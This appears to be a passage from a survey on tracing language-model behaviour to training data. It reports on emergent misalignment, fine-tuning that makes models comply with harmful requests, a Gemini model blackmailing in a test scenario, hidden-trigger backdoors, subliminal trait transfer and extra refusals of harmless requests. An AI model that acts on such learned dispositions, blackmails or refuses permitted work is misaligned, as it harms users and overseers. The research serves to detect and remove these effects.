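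Relabelling removes the error but keeps the image. If the 11 in the four-number data was a mistyped 1, deleting it gives a prediction of 3, while correcting it gives 2.5. The score doesn't provide the right label, unless there are only two classes and the given one is certainly wrong. A person inspecting the image can supply the label. An automatic system could use the model's prediction, but if the example was rare and correctly labelled, this would replace the correct label with a wrong one. A more cautious option is to discard only the label and train with a method that can also learn from unlabelled images.

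## Can the scores find harmful examples in a training set?

A training example can have a correct label and still teach a model something its developers don't want. A chatbot's training data may contain insults, or clear and accurate answers to dangerous requests. A few such examples can be enough to change the model's behavior. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took a version of Llama 2 that refuses harmful requests and fine-tuned it on 20 harmful examples and more than 200 harmless ones. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.24% to 90%.

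Fine-tuning a model on bad data in a narrow domain can also cause broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice misbehaved on unrelated questions. A developer whose model starts recommending violence may therefore have to look for the cause among programming exercises.

Harmful examples tend to resemble each other, unlike random labelling errors. This makes self-influence less useful, because each harmful example supports the others, but a few known examples can help find the rest.

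### From samples to scores

The developer collects a reference set of prompts with responses that show the unwanted behaviour, then inspects the training examples with the highest average scores over this set. Averaging over many samples matters because a training example can score highly for a single response by sharing its subject, length or vocabulary, and may have nothing to do with the harm.

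Li and colleagues tested this kind of search in 2024, but used one harmful response at a time. They mixed 20 harmful training examples with different numbers of harmless ones and checked how often the highest-scoring example was harmful. They compared three influence methods with representation similarity, which scores examples by how similar the model's internal activations are. One of the influence methods, DataInf, is a fast approximation that avoids inverting the full Hessian.

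| Model | Harmful share of data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 29% | 41% | 53% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 98% |
| Mistral | 50% | 83% | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Mistral | 25% | 35% | 35% | 8% | 98% |
| Mistral | 8% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 96% |

In the most diluted mixture, 8% of randomly picked training examples would have been harmful, so two of the methods did far worse than chance on Llama 2. Something must have made them rank harmless examples too high. When the model gave instructions for insider trading, for example, LiSSA traced the response to an explanation of linear regression. Long gradients are a likely cause, since none of the three methods divides by gradient length, and Chang and colleagues saw the same outliers come up for many reference examples.

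Li and colleagues give three other reasons. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate in a large model, fine-tuning may stop before the loss reaches a minimum, and a change in the parameters may not change the model's behaviour. The last would be the most serious because better computation can't fix it.

Representation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but in the 8% mixture, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and only 16% for Mistral.

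### Finding fewer than 100 examples among 10,000

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the search more realistic in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods on language models with a track for toxic and biased data. Each test hides between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chat conversations. Another 10 to 30 examples from the same unsafe collection serve as the reference set. After fine-tuning a model on the mixture, Jiao and colleagues ranked all training examples by their average score over the reference set.

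They judged the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe examples that get flagged. The area is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets less than 0.01 because fewer than 1% of the examples are unsafe.

The AUC from the last section would make a poor ranking look good here. If 500 harmless conversations ranked ahead of all 70 unsafe ones, the AUC would be 0.95. The area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.065, which better reflects that a reviewer would have to read 500 harmless conversations before reaching the first unsafe one.

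In a second version of the test, the training data also contain 66 to 121 refusals, which are conversations where someone makes a harmful request and the assistant declines. Developers add such examples to make models safer, so a good filter has to leave them in.

The table gives averages over three unsafe collections. LESS is a form of gradient similarity that rescales the gradients much as the optimiser does and then compares their directions. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are safety classifiers, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

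| Method | Model that provides the scores | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Itself | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Itself | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Itself | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.567 | 0.442 |
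| Gradient dot product | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| LESS | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Every method did far better than chance, so the 2024 results were too pessimistic to hold in general. The cosine also beat the dot product, which fits the suspicion about gradient length. But comparing representations again gave the best result without refusals, and adding refusals to the data made the attribution methods much less accurate while hardly affecting WildGuard.

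Jiao and colleagues blame the attribution methods' errors on style. The methods had ranked many of the refusals among the top 100 examples. A refusal repeats the subject and much of the wording of the harmful request, and differs from a harmful response mainly in whether the assistant complies.

Suppose the first number in a gradient reflects how much a conversation is about something dangerous, and the second is positive if the assistant helps and negative if it refuses. An unsafe reference example has the gradient $(3,1)$. Its dot product is 10 with an unsafe training example that has the same gradient, 8 with a refusal whose gradient is $(3,-1)$, and 0 with a chat about cooking whose gradient is $(0,0)$. The unsafe example is easy to tell from the cooking chat, but the refusal scores almost as high, so small variations between examples can rank a refusal above an unsafe example.

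The averages hide large differences between the collections. On JailbreakBench, a set of requests meant to get past a model's safety training, LESS fell from 0.767 to 0.114 with the 8-billion-parameter model. On XSTest-response it rose from 0.615 to 0.744. WildGuard did worst on ToxicChat, with 0.560 before the refusals were added. Some of its high average may come from an advantage on XSTest-response, which was introduced in the same paper as WildGuard, although Llama Guard 3 did almost as well on that collection.

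### Where the reference samples come from

Using the model's own bad responses as reference samples failed badly in DATE-LM, although they are the obvious choice because they are what the developer wants to explain. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the reference responses with unsafe ones that a 1-billion-parameter model had written itself, LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench and from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response, both no better than chance. They attribute this to noise in the gradients of such responses.

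It isn't a general rule, though. In their tests of emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own worst responses and still got useful scores. But half of their training data was harmful, which makes harmful examples much easier to find.

### Does removing the flagged examples help?

Detecting harmful examples is useful only if removing them improves the model. Jiao and colleagues took the data without refusals, removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained the models. GPT-4o then rated the new models' responses from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full compliance with a harmful request.

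In all nine combinations of model and collection, removing the examples that LESS flagged led to the fewest responses with a score of 5. For the 8-billion-parameter model on XSTest-response, the share of such responses was 86% with all the data, 72% after filtering with LESS and 86% after filtering with WildGuard. It was 62% for a model trained without any of the unsafe examples. So filtering with LESS made the models safer than filtering with WildGuard, even though WildGuard was better on average at finding the unsafe examples. This is consistent with LESS being designed to estimate the effects of examples instead of judging their text.

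The individual results are noisy, however. Representation similarity ranked the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly for the 8-billion-parameter model, yet removing the 30 examples it ranked highest raised the share of harmful responses from 60% to 74%. On ToxicChat, filtering with LESS led to fewer harmful responses (23%) than training without any unsafe examples (32%). Jiao and colleagues didn't compare these results with those from removing 30 examples at random.

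### Scoring words instead of documents

The unsafe examples in DATE-LM are separate conversations, but in pretraining data the harmful part may be one sentence in a long web page, and a score for the whole page can hide it. Suppose a page has 2,000 tokens. Ten toxic ones contribute +5 each to the score, and the other 1,990 contribute −0.05 each. The total is about −50, so the page appears to have made the model less toxic.

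In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first showed that the standard method does little to reduce toxicity. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and scored the training examples with EK-FAC, using toxic completions as the reference set. Removing up to 10% of the data and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data lowered it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

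IF-Guide therefore gives every token its own score. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so one can split the gradient in the same way. The score of token $j$ in document $z$ is

$$s_j(z)=\left(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}\right)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_j,\theta),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of toxic and harmless reference texts. Subtracting the second average removes what the two kinds of text share, such as punctuation and common words. In the example with the refusals, subtracting a refusal's gradient from the unsafe one leaves $(0,2)$. The unsafe training example then scores 2, the cooking chat 0 and the refusal −2. The methods in DATE-LM don't make this subtraction, and Coalson and colleagues subtracted harmless text in general rather than refusals, so it remains to be seen how much it would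 help there.

Simply taking the tokens with the highest scores didn't work well either, so IF-Guide has a longer procedure:

1. Mark the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. A single odd token in a long document then counts for little.
3. Go down the list of documents and select each marked token together with the tokens directly before and after it.
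4. Stop when the selection reaches 2% of all tokens.

The last step is to train a new model that avoids the selected tokens. Normal training raises the probability of every token in the data. IF-Guide lowers the probability of the selected ones by minimising

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(z_j)+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(z_j),$$

where $T$ is the set of selected tokens in the document, $p(z_j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ after reading the text before it, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. With $\lambda=0$, training just ignores the selected tokens.

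Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity by generating 25 short completions for each prompt and counting the prompts with at least one toxic completion. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The results below are for a model with 410 million parameters.

| How the model was trained | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normally, on all the data | 58% | 20.8 |
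| Without documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33% | 20.6 |
| Ignoring IF-Guide's tokens | 26% | 20.8 |
| Penalising the tokens with the highest standard influence | 43% | 21.0 |
| Penalising documents that the classifier flags | 21% | 88.4 |
| Penalising IF-Guide's tokens | 9% | 21.9 |

IF-Guide's selection was better than the classifier's, but the reduction from 33% to 26% is modest. Most of the improvement comes from penalising the selected tokens instead of leaving them out. The tokens also have to be selected precisely, since applying the penalty to whole documents ruined the model's ability to predict text.

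The same classifier, Detoxify, picked the toxic reference texts and judged the final completions, so the new models might have avoided only the toxicity that Detoxify recognises. Coalson and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes without swear words. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 56% to 23%, compared with 41% after filtering with Detoxify. The improvement is smaller than in the first evaluation, but it is not an artefact of one classifier.

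The method needs far more reference text than DATE-LM provides. About 10,000 samples gave nearly the full benefit, while 1,000 left 19% of prompts with a toxic completion. The method also somewhat reduces the quality of larger models trained from scratch. Perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Applying the penalty while fine-tuning an existing model reduced toxicity about as much and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%.

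Scoring a billion tokens with that Llama model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Switching to the 160-million-parameter model, along with some other savings, cut this to 7.5 hours. The tokens selected by two models typically overlapped by less than half, yet the selections reduced toxicity almost equally well. Apparently, reducing toxicity doesn't require finding every harmful token, or even the same ones each time.

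### Removing the noise from representations

Neutral words also cause problems for methods that compare representations. The answer to a dangerous request consists mostly of ordinary words and harmless facts, which also affect its representation. A 2026 paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, proposes Denoised Representation Attribution, which reduces this noise in the representations of both the training examples and the unsafe reference examples.

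The method considerably improved attribution on two tasks, filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias. It also did better than the leading methods, which are mostly moderation classifiers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) takes a related approach, using both the representations and their gradients. It has been tested on harmful content and on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data.

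### Using a direction instead of examples

Kowal and colleagues avoid relying on the wording of particular responses in another way. Concept Influence measures a training example's effect on the model's activation along a direction that represents a trait. They tested it on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless.

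They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each mixture. A language model then rated how "evil" its answers to unrelated questions were, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered this rating substantially on all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions each time. Training only on the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could make the model much more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected part.

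So the scores do more than separate bad examples from good ones. Training on the bad half alone would probably also make the model worse, but a set of 10% to 20% is small enough to include only the worst of the bad examples. Still, harmful examples are easy to find when they make up half the mixture, and Kowal and colleagues don't discuss how removing examples at random would have compared.

The two methods also picked different kinds of text. The fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. For this answer, ordinary influence functions picked training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence picked examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, nearly all from the harmful half.

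The much faster vector filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths problems. A wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour, so only a method that takes into account what the model learns from the sum can detect the link between them.

On more ordinary data, the vector filter, which takes little compute, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of over 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% is toxic. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil rating of 0.8. Part of this improvement may come from using less data, since the evil rating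 rose with the amount of training data.

### Classifiers, judges and attribution

The main argument for attribution is that it doesn't need a list of harms. A moderation classifier detects the categories its developers chose, such as hate speech or violence. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, point out that this makes such classifiers less adaptable to new safety concerns. For example, they aren't designed to flag a maths solution that doubles a number instead of halving it. Attribution needs only samples of the behaviour that results from training on the harmful examples, or a direction that represents that behaviour.

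This argument is weaker against a language model used as a judge, because the developer can describe any harm in the judge's instructions. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* mixed emergent-misalignment data with benign data and found that a judge was the best method, followed by a probe, which is a direction in the model's activations.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) had the opposite result on a problem that arose by accident. OLMo 2, an open language model, had been trained on 378,000 pairs of responses to prefer the accepted response in each pair. Afterwards it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with an instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the difference in activations between the new and old responses to 150 such prompts, which gave a direction. A training pair scored high if the difference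 in activations between its accepted and rejected responses pointed the same way.

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by LESS or by a judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. When the fewest pairs were removed, though, LESS and the judge both worked better. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge.

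Many of the top pairs had the harmful answer marked as the better one. Swapping the labels instead of deleting the pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but made results in maths slightly worse. A classifier that only reads the text of both responses would detect that one is harmful, but it would also need to check which one is marked as better.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which He and colleagues used gradients to identify harmless-looking examples that undo a model's safety training. A judge that reads only the text may miss them.

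For harms that are already well known, a good classifier is the better first step. It can check the data before any training, does not flag harmless refusals and works for every model that will use the data. Attribution becomes more useful when a trained model does something unexpected and the classifier finds no cause. But the reference set used for attribution can only represent behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

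Kowal and colleagues tried to get around this limit in a small experiment. They trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text in response to a hidden trigger. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, they compared the model's internal features before and after this training and found new ones. Scoring the training examples by their influence on such features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where chance would give 0.5. Finding an unknown behaviour in a large model is much harder, because ordinary training creates many new features and most of them are harmless.

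## Can deleting the highest-scoring examples remove an unwanted behaviour?

Deleting the highest-scoring examples can remove a behaviour that comes from a distinct part of the training data. It often fails for habits, such as presenting both sides of every question, that a language model learns from ordinary, mixed fine-tuning data. These habits may not come from any particular examples.

### Seven habits of OLMo 3

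In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tested such habits in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They used OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers put an extra stage, called mid-training, between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained model and did the following:

1. Fine-tune the model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data. To save computing time, they used LoRA instead of changing all the parameters.
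2. Choose seven behaviours that differ between the mid-trained and the fine-tuned model. Write 100 test questions for each, and let another language model rate the answers.
3. Score every training example for its contribution to each behaviour.
4. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores, retrain from the mid-trained model and ask the questions again. Then do the same with 25%.
5. Compare the results with those from removing the same number of random examples.

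The seven behaviours were using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical theories such as utilitarianism, leaning politically liberal, giving answers that suit the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee tried four kinds of scoring. EK-FAC was the main gradient-based method. A probe separated synthetic responses that strongly showed the behaviour from responses that showed the opposite. A third method compared the shift in activations that fine-tuning caused on a training example with the shift it caused on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth used a language model judge to rate each example from −5 to 5.

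For six of the seven behaviours, filtering was generally no better than random removal. The probe seemed to work for ethical theories, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so that fine-tuning run had probably gone badly. Rosser and Lee also used the judge's ranking to remove more and more examples of presenting both sides. The behaviour declined, but no faster than with random removal.

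The most surprising result is that removing 2,500 examples didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". The scores may have ranked some of those 50 too low to be removed, so deleting every example with such a phrase would have been a more direct test. The judge's instructions may also have been a problem. The judge was told to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which have little to do with bold text, for instance.

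Refusal was the exception, since removing the examples chosen by the judge or the probe clearly reduced it. Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned a model only on programming problems, which didn't increase refusals at all. When they added the top 25% of refusal examples, the model began to refuse, so these examples do teach refusal.

### A test with a known cause

The filters could have failed because the scores were bad at finding the responsible examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone doesn't. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

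| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but the model gave twice as many misaligned answers after EK-FAC's removals as after the activation method's. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC's failure on the seven habits is therefore weak evidence. The failures of the judge and the probe are stronger evidence because both worked well here.

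But this test was a lot easier. The risky advice came from a separate source and made up half the data, and each method removed exactly as many examples as there were risky ones. A judge that can distinguish financial advice from small talk may still miss whatever makes a model lean liberal.

The main experiment also used a reduced version of the real training. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official model. Retraining took most of the time and money, which limited the number of runs, so small effects of filtering could have gone unnoticed. Full fine-tuning on all the data might give different results.

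### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee think that fine-tuning mostly elicits these behaviours instead of teaching them, meaning that the model could already produce them and fine-tuning makes them appear more often. If a model has already learned to act as an assistant that presents both sides, almost any example of an assistant at work could bring out that behaviour.

OLMo 3 had plenty of opportunity to learn such behaviour during mid-training, before it was fine-tuned. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the mid-training data contain 100 billion tokens, of which about 1.1% come from Tulu 3, an earlier fine-tuning collection, 5% from another set of instructions and over 6% from reasoning written out by language models. The Tulu 3 part alone has about 1.45 million examples, nearly 60 times as many as Rosser and Lee used for fine-tuning.

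Their experiments also support this explanation. A model they fine-tuned only on programming problems still developed a liberal lean and presented both sides. Its use of bold text and its habit of telling users that their feelings are valid increased less. In another test, they cut off responses from the official fine-tuned model just before the behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. For most behaviours, it continued much as the fine-tuned model did. The exceptions were refusal and validating users' feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught those two.

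Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks that mark bold text in the training examples. The retrained model used bold just as often as before, which suggests it didn't learn bold text from those examples.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found something similar for general instruction following. They fine-tuned models on a single narrow task and compared their answers to all kinds of requests with those of a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The table shows how often a judge preferred the narrowly trained model, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

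| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | OLMo, February 2024, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems could write a recipe when asked. The OLMo result matters most because its developers hadn't intentionally included instruction data in its pretraining. Fine-tuning on chess games hardly helped, so the choice of fine-tuning data still matters.

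*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to get a behaviour out of a model, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task with the model's help. Strong performance could require a program of megabytes or even gigabytes with a pretrained model, but less than a kilobyte was enough after post-training, which includes fine-tuning. The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, so this is only indirect evidence about habits like a liberal lean.

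Earlier exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. Rosser and Lee repeated some of the experiments on a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through mid-training. This version gave usable assistant answers only 0.6% of the time before fine-tuning. It needed four times as much fine-tuning, after which it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for feelings, but still less well than they had expected. And in the original experiment, talk of valid feelings was hard to filter out even though fine-tuning seems to have taught it.

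### A little in every example

Each example may contribute only a little to the behaviour, so removing a tenth of them would leave most of the effect in place. An extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model, another copy of the original, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

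Cloud and colleagues also proved that this can happen with any training data. As *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) explains, one small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher on average, if both started from the same parameters. The reason is easy to see for a squared-error loss. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some input change with the parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The dot product of this move with the direction to the teacher is

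$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So the step never moves the model away from the teacher, whether the input is about cats or numbers. An influence score could correctly give every example a small positive value, and deleting the highest-scoring tenth would do little to remove the behaviour.

Subliminal learning in this strict sense probably doesn't explain the OLMo result. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning), the responses in OLMo's data come from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Those models didn't start from OLMo's parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply.

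The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappears when training updates all the parameters. With LoRA, it depends on the rank of the added matrices, which limits how complex a change they can make. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. Rosser and Lee used rank 64, at which several animal preferences transferred especially well, so it would be useful to repeat their experiment without LoRA.

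Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely the signal is spread. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that leaving these tokens out of training mostly stops the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a test that left out only the first token in each example where the teacher departed from the original model. A measure of the trait still rose from 1.1 with 10,000 examples to 7.1 with 60,000, compared with 2.0 to 8.5 when training used every token. In both cases the signal is present in many examples, so ranking whole examples is a poor way to remove it.

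Traits can also pass between unrelated models. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model's trait reached students from other model families even after the data was filtered by meaning. The paper itself tested artificial records of AI agents at work. Removing harmful actions from the records didn't remove the misalignment caused by training on them, but generating harmless records from the start reduced it. The paper attributes this to the disposition of the model that wrote the records.

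### Deleting examples and replacing them

Redundancy is a simpler explanation. If any large enough part of the data produces a behaviour, removing a few examples has no effect, just as removing one of two copies of a document doesn't make a model forget the fact in it. Google DeepMind tested this by replacing responses instead of deleting them.

The experiment used a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned, and 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. One training set paired the prompts with OLMo's original responses, and another paired them with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers looked at two odd behaviours of finished Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing somebody in an artificial test scenario. Both appeared after training on Gemini's responses and largely disappeared with OLMo's. Since the prompts and starting model were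 the same, the responses must have made the difference.

They then changed the data for only the 734 of 10,000 prompts where one of the two responses mentioned a date. Switching these prompts from Gemini's responses to OLMo's removed the doubts about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar when they switched or dropped 540 prompts where one of the responses involved role-play.

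Suppose the earlier model that always predicts the mean has 1,000 training values, all equal to 5. Deleting 50 of them leaves the prediction at 5, while changing those 50 to −5 lowers it to 4.5. A language model can do more than take an average, because it can learn a different response for a particular kind of prompt. If the prompts about dates are missing, it has to rely on the other Gemini responses, which may show the same doubts in a milder form.

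This doesn't work for every behaviour. Gemini also tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. This tendency weakened when training used OLMo's prompts, whichever model had written the responses, so replacing the responses would probably have done little.

Deletion can still work if the cause is concentrated enough, as it was in Goodfire's preference data. Twenty language models wrote the responses in that data. Dropping every pair with a response from any of the four worst models reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%, more than removing the highest-scoring pairs did. It can therefore help to look for bad sources as well as bad examples.

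### Rewriting the influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting and replacing examples chosen by influence scores. The behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their reference set was 300 such questions, each paired with a response that declines to answer. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples against this set. For each of four models, they took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it.

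One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. In a low-scoring example, someone asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response was a vague comparison.

Luo and colleagues then retrained the models from the same starting point with the data in the same order. They deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with stock sentences that declined to answer or agreed to help.

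Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, and abstention sometimes moved in the direction opposite to the prediction. Choosing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, or using other weights, didn't produce a clear pattern.

Rewriting worked in both directions. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions when the new responses declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
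|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model. The models also declined more questions they should have answered. For the larger OLMo 2, justified abstentions fell from 77% of all abstentions to 71% or 68%, depending on which group of examples Luo and colleagues rewrote.

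The influence formula helps to explain why rewriting has a larger effect. If $s_{\text{old}}$ is an example's score with its original response and $s_{\text{new}}$ its score with the new one, the estimated effects on abstention are

$$\text{deletion: }-\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{n},\qquad \text{rewriting: }\frac{s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}}{n}.$$

Suppose the vague answer about music scores −1, and a response that declines to answer would score 9. Deleting the example then helps by $1/n$, but rewriting it helps by $10/n$. Luo and colleagues calculated both scores for the chosen examples, keeping the model fixed. The new responses scored higher on average in both groups, and the change was largest for the examples that had originally discouraged abstention.

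This means that influence scores can find prompts where a different response would matter, even when deleting the examples does little. It doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, so the chosen examples may have in common only that they resemble unanswerable questions. In the smaller OLMo 2, EK-FAC still chose better examples for rewriting than TRAK, gradient similarity, plain loss or a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe did nearly as well when responses were rewritten to agree to help, but many of the examples it chose already had responses that declined to answer, so rewriting those to decline could achieve little. The comparison didn't include using a language model to look for unanswerable questions, which might work well.

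Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the larger OLMo 2. On one set of harmful requests, the model's safety score was 79% with the original data and 78% after deleting either the highest- or the lowest-scoring examples. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised it to 88%, while rewriting random examples raised it to 80%. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as agreements to help lowered the score to 33%, but rewriting random examples this way lowered it almost as much, to 35%. Rewriting examples as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

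Influence scores take less compute to calculate on a small model. Luo and colleagues also used the ranking from the smaller OLMo 2 to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models, and it generally beat random choice there too. But rewriting requires knowing what the model should do instead. That is easy for abstention, where a stock sentence is enough. To correct a liberal lean, somebody would have to decide what a neutral answer looks like and write one for each chosen prompt.

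## Can influence estimates delete data from a trained model without retraining?

All the experiments on unwanted behaviour retrained the model after changing the data. A hospital with a large model can't practically do that every time a patient withdraws consent. Influence estimates predict how the parameters would change without the patient's record, so the hospital could make that change directly. This works for simple models, sometimes with a mathematical guarantee. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, although one method produced results close to those of retraining on small image classifiers.

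### Exact and approximate unlearning

The standard for a deletion is a model trained only on the retain set. Training is random, so one has to compare the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two fixed models. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call unlearning exact if the unlearned model has the same probability distribution as a retrained one. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set $T$ of possible models, it requires

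$$P(\text{unlearned}\in T)\le e^{\epsilon}P(\text{retrained}\in T)+\delta,$$

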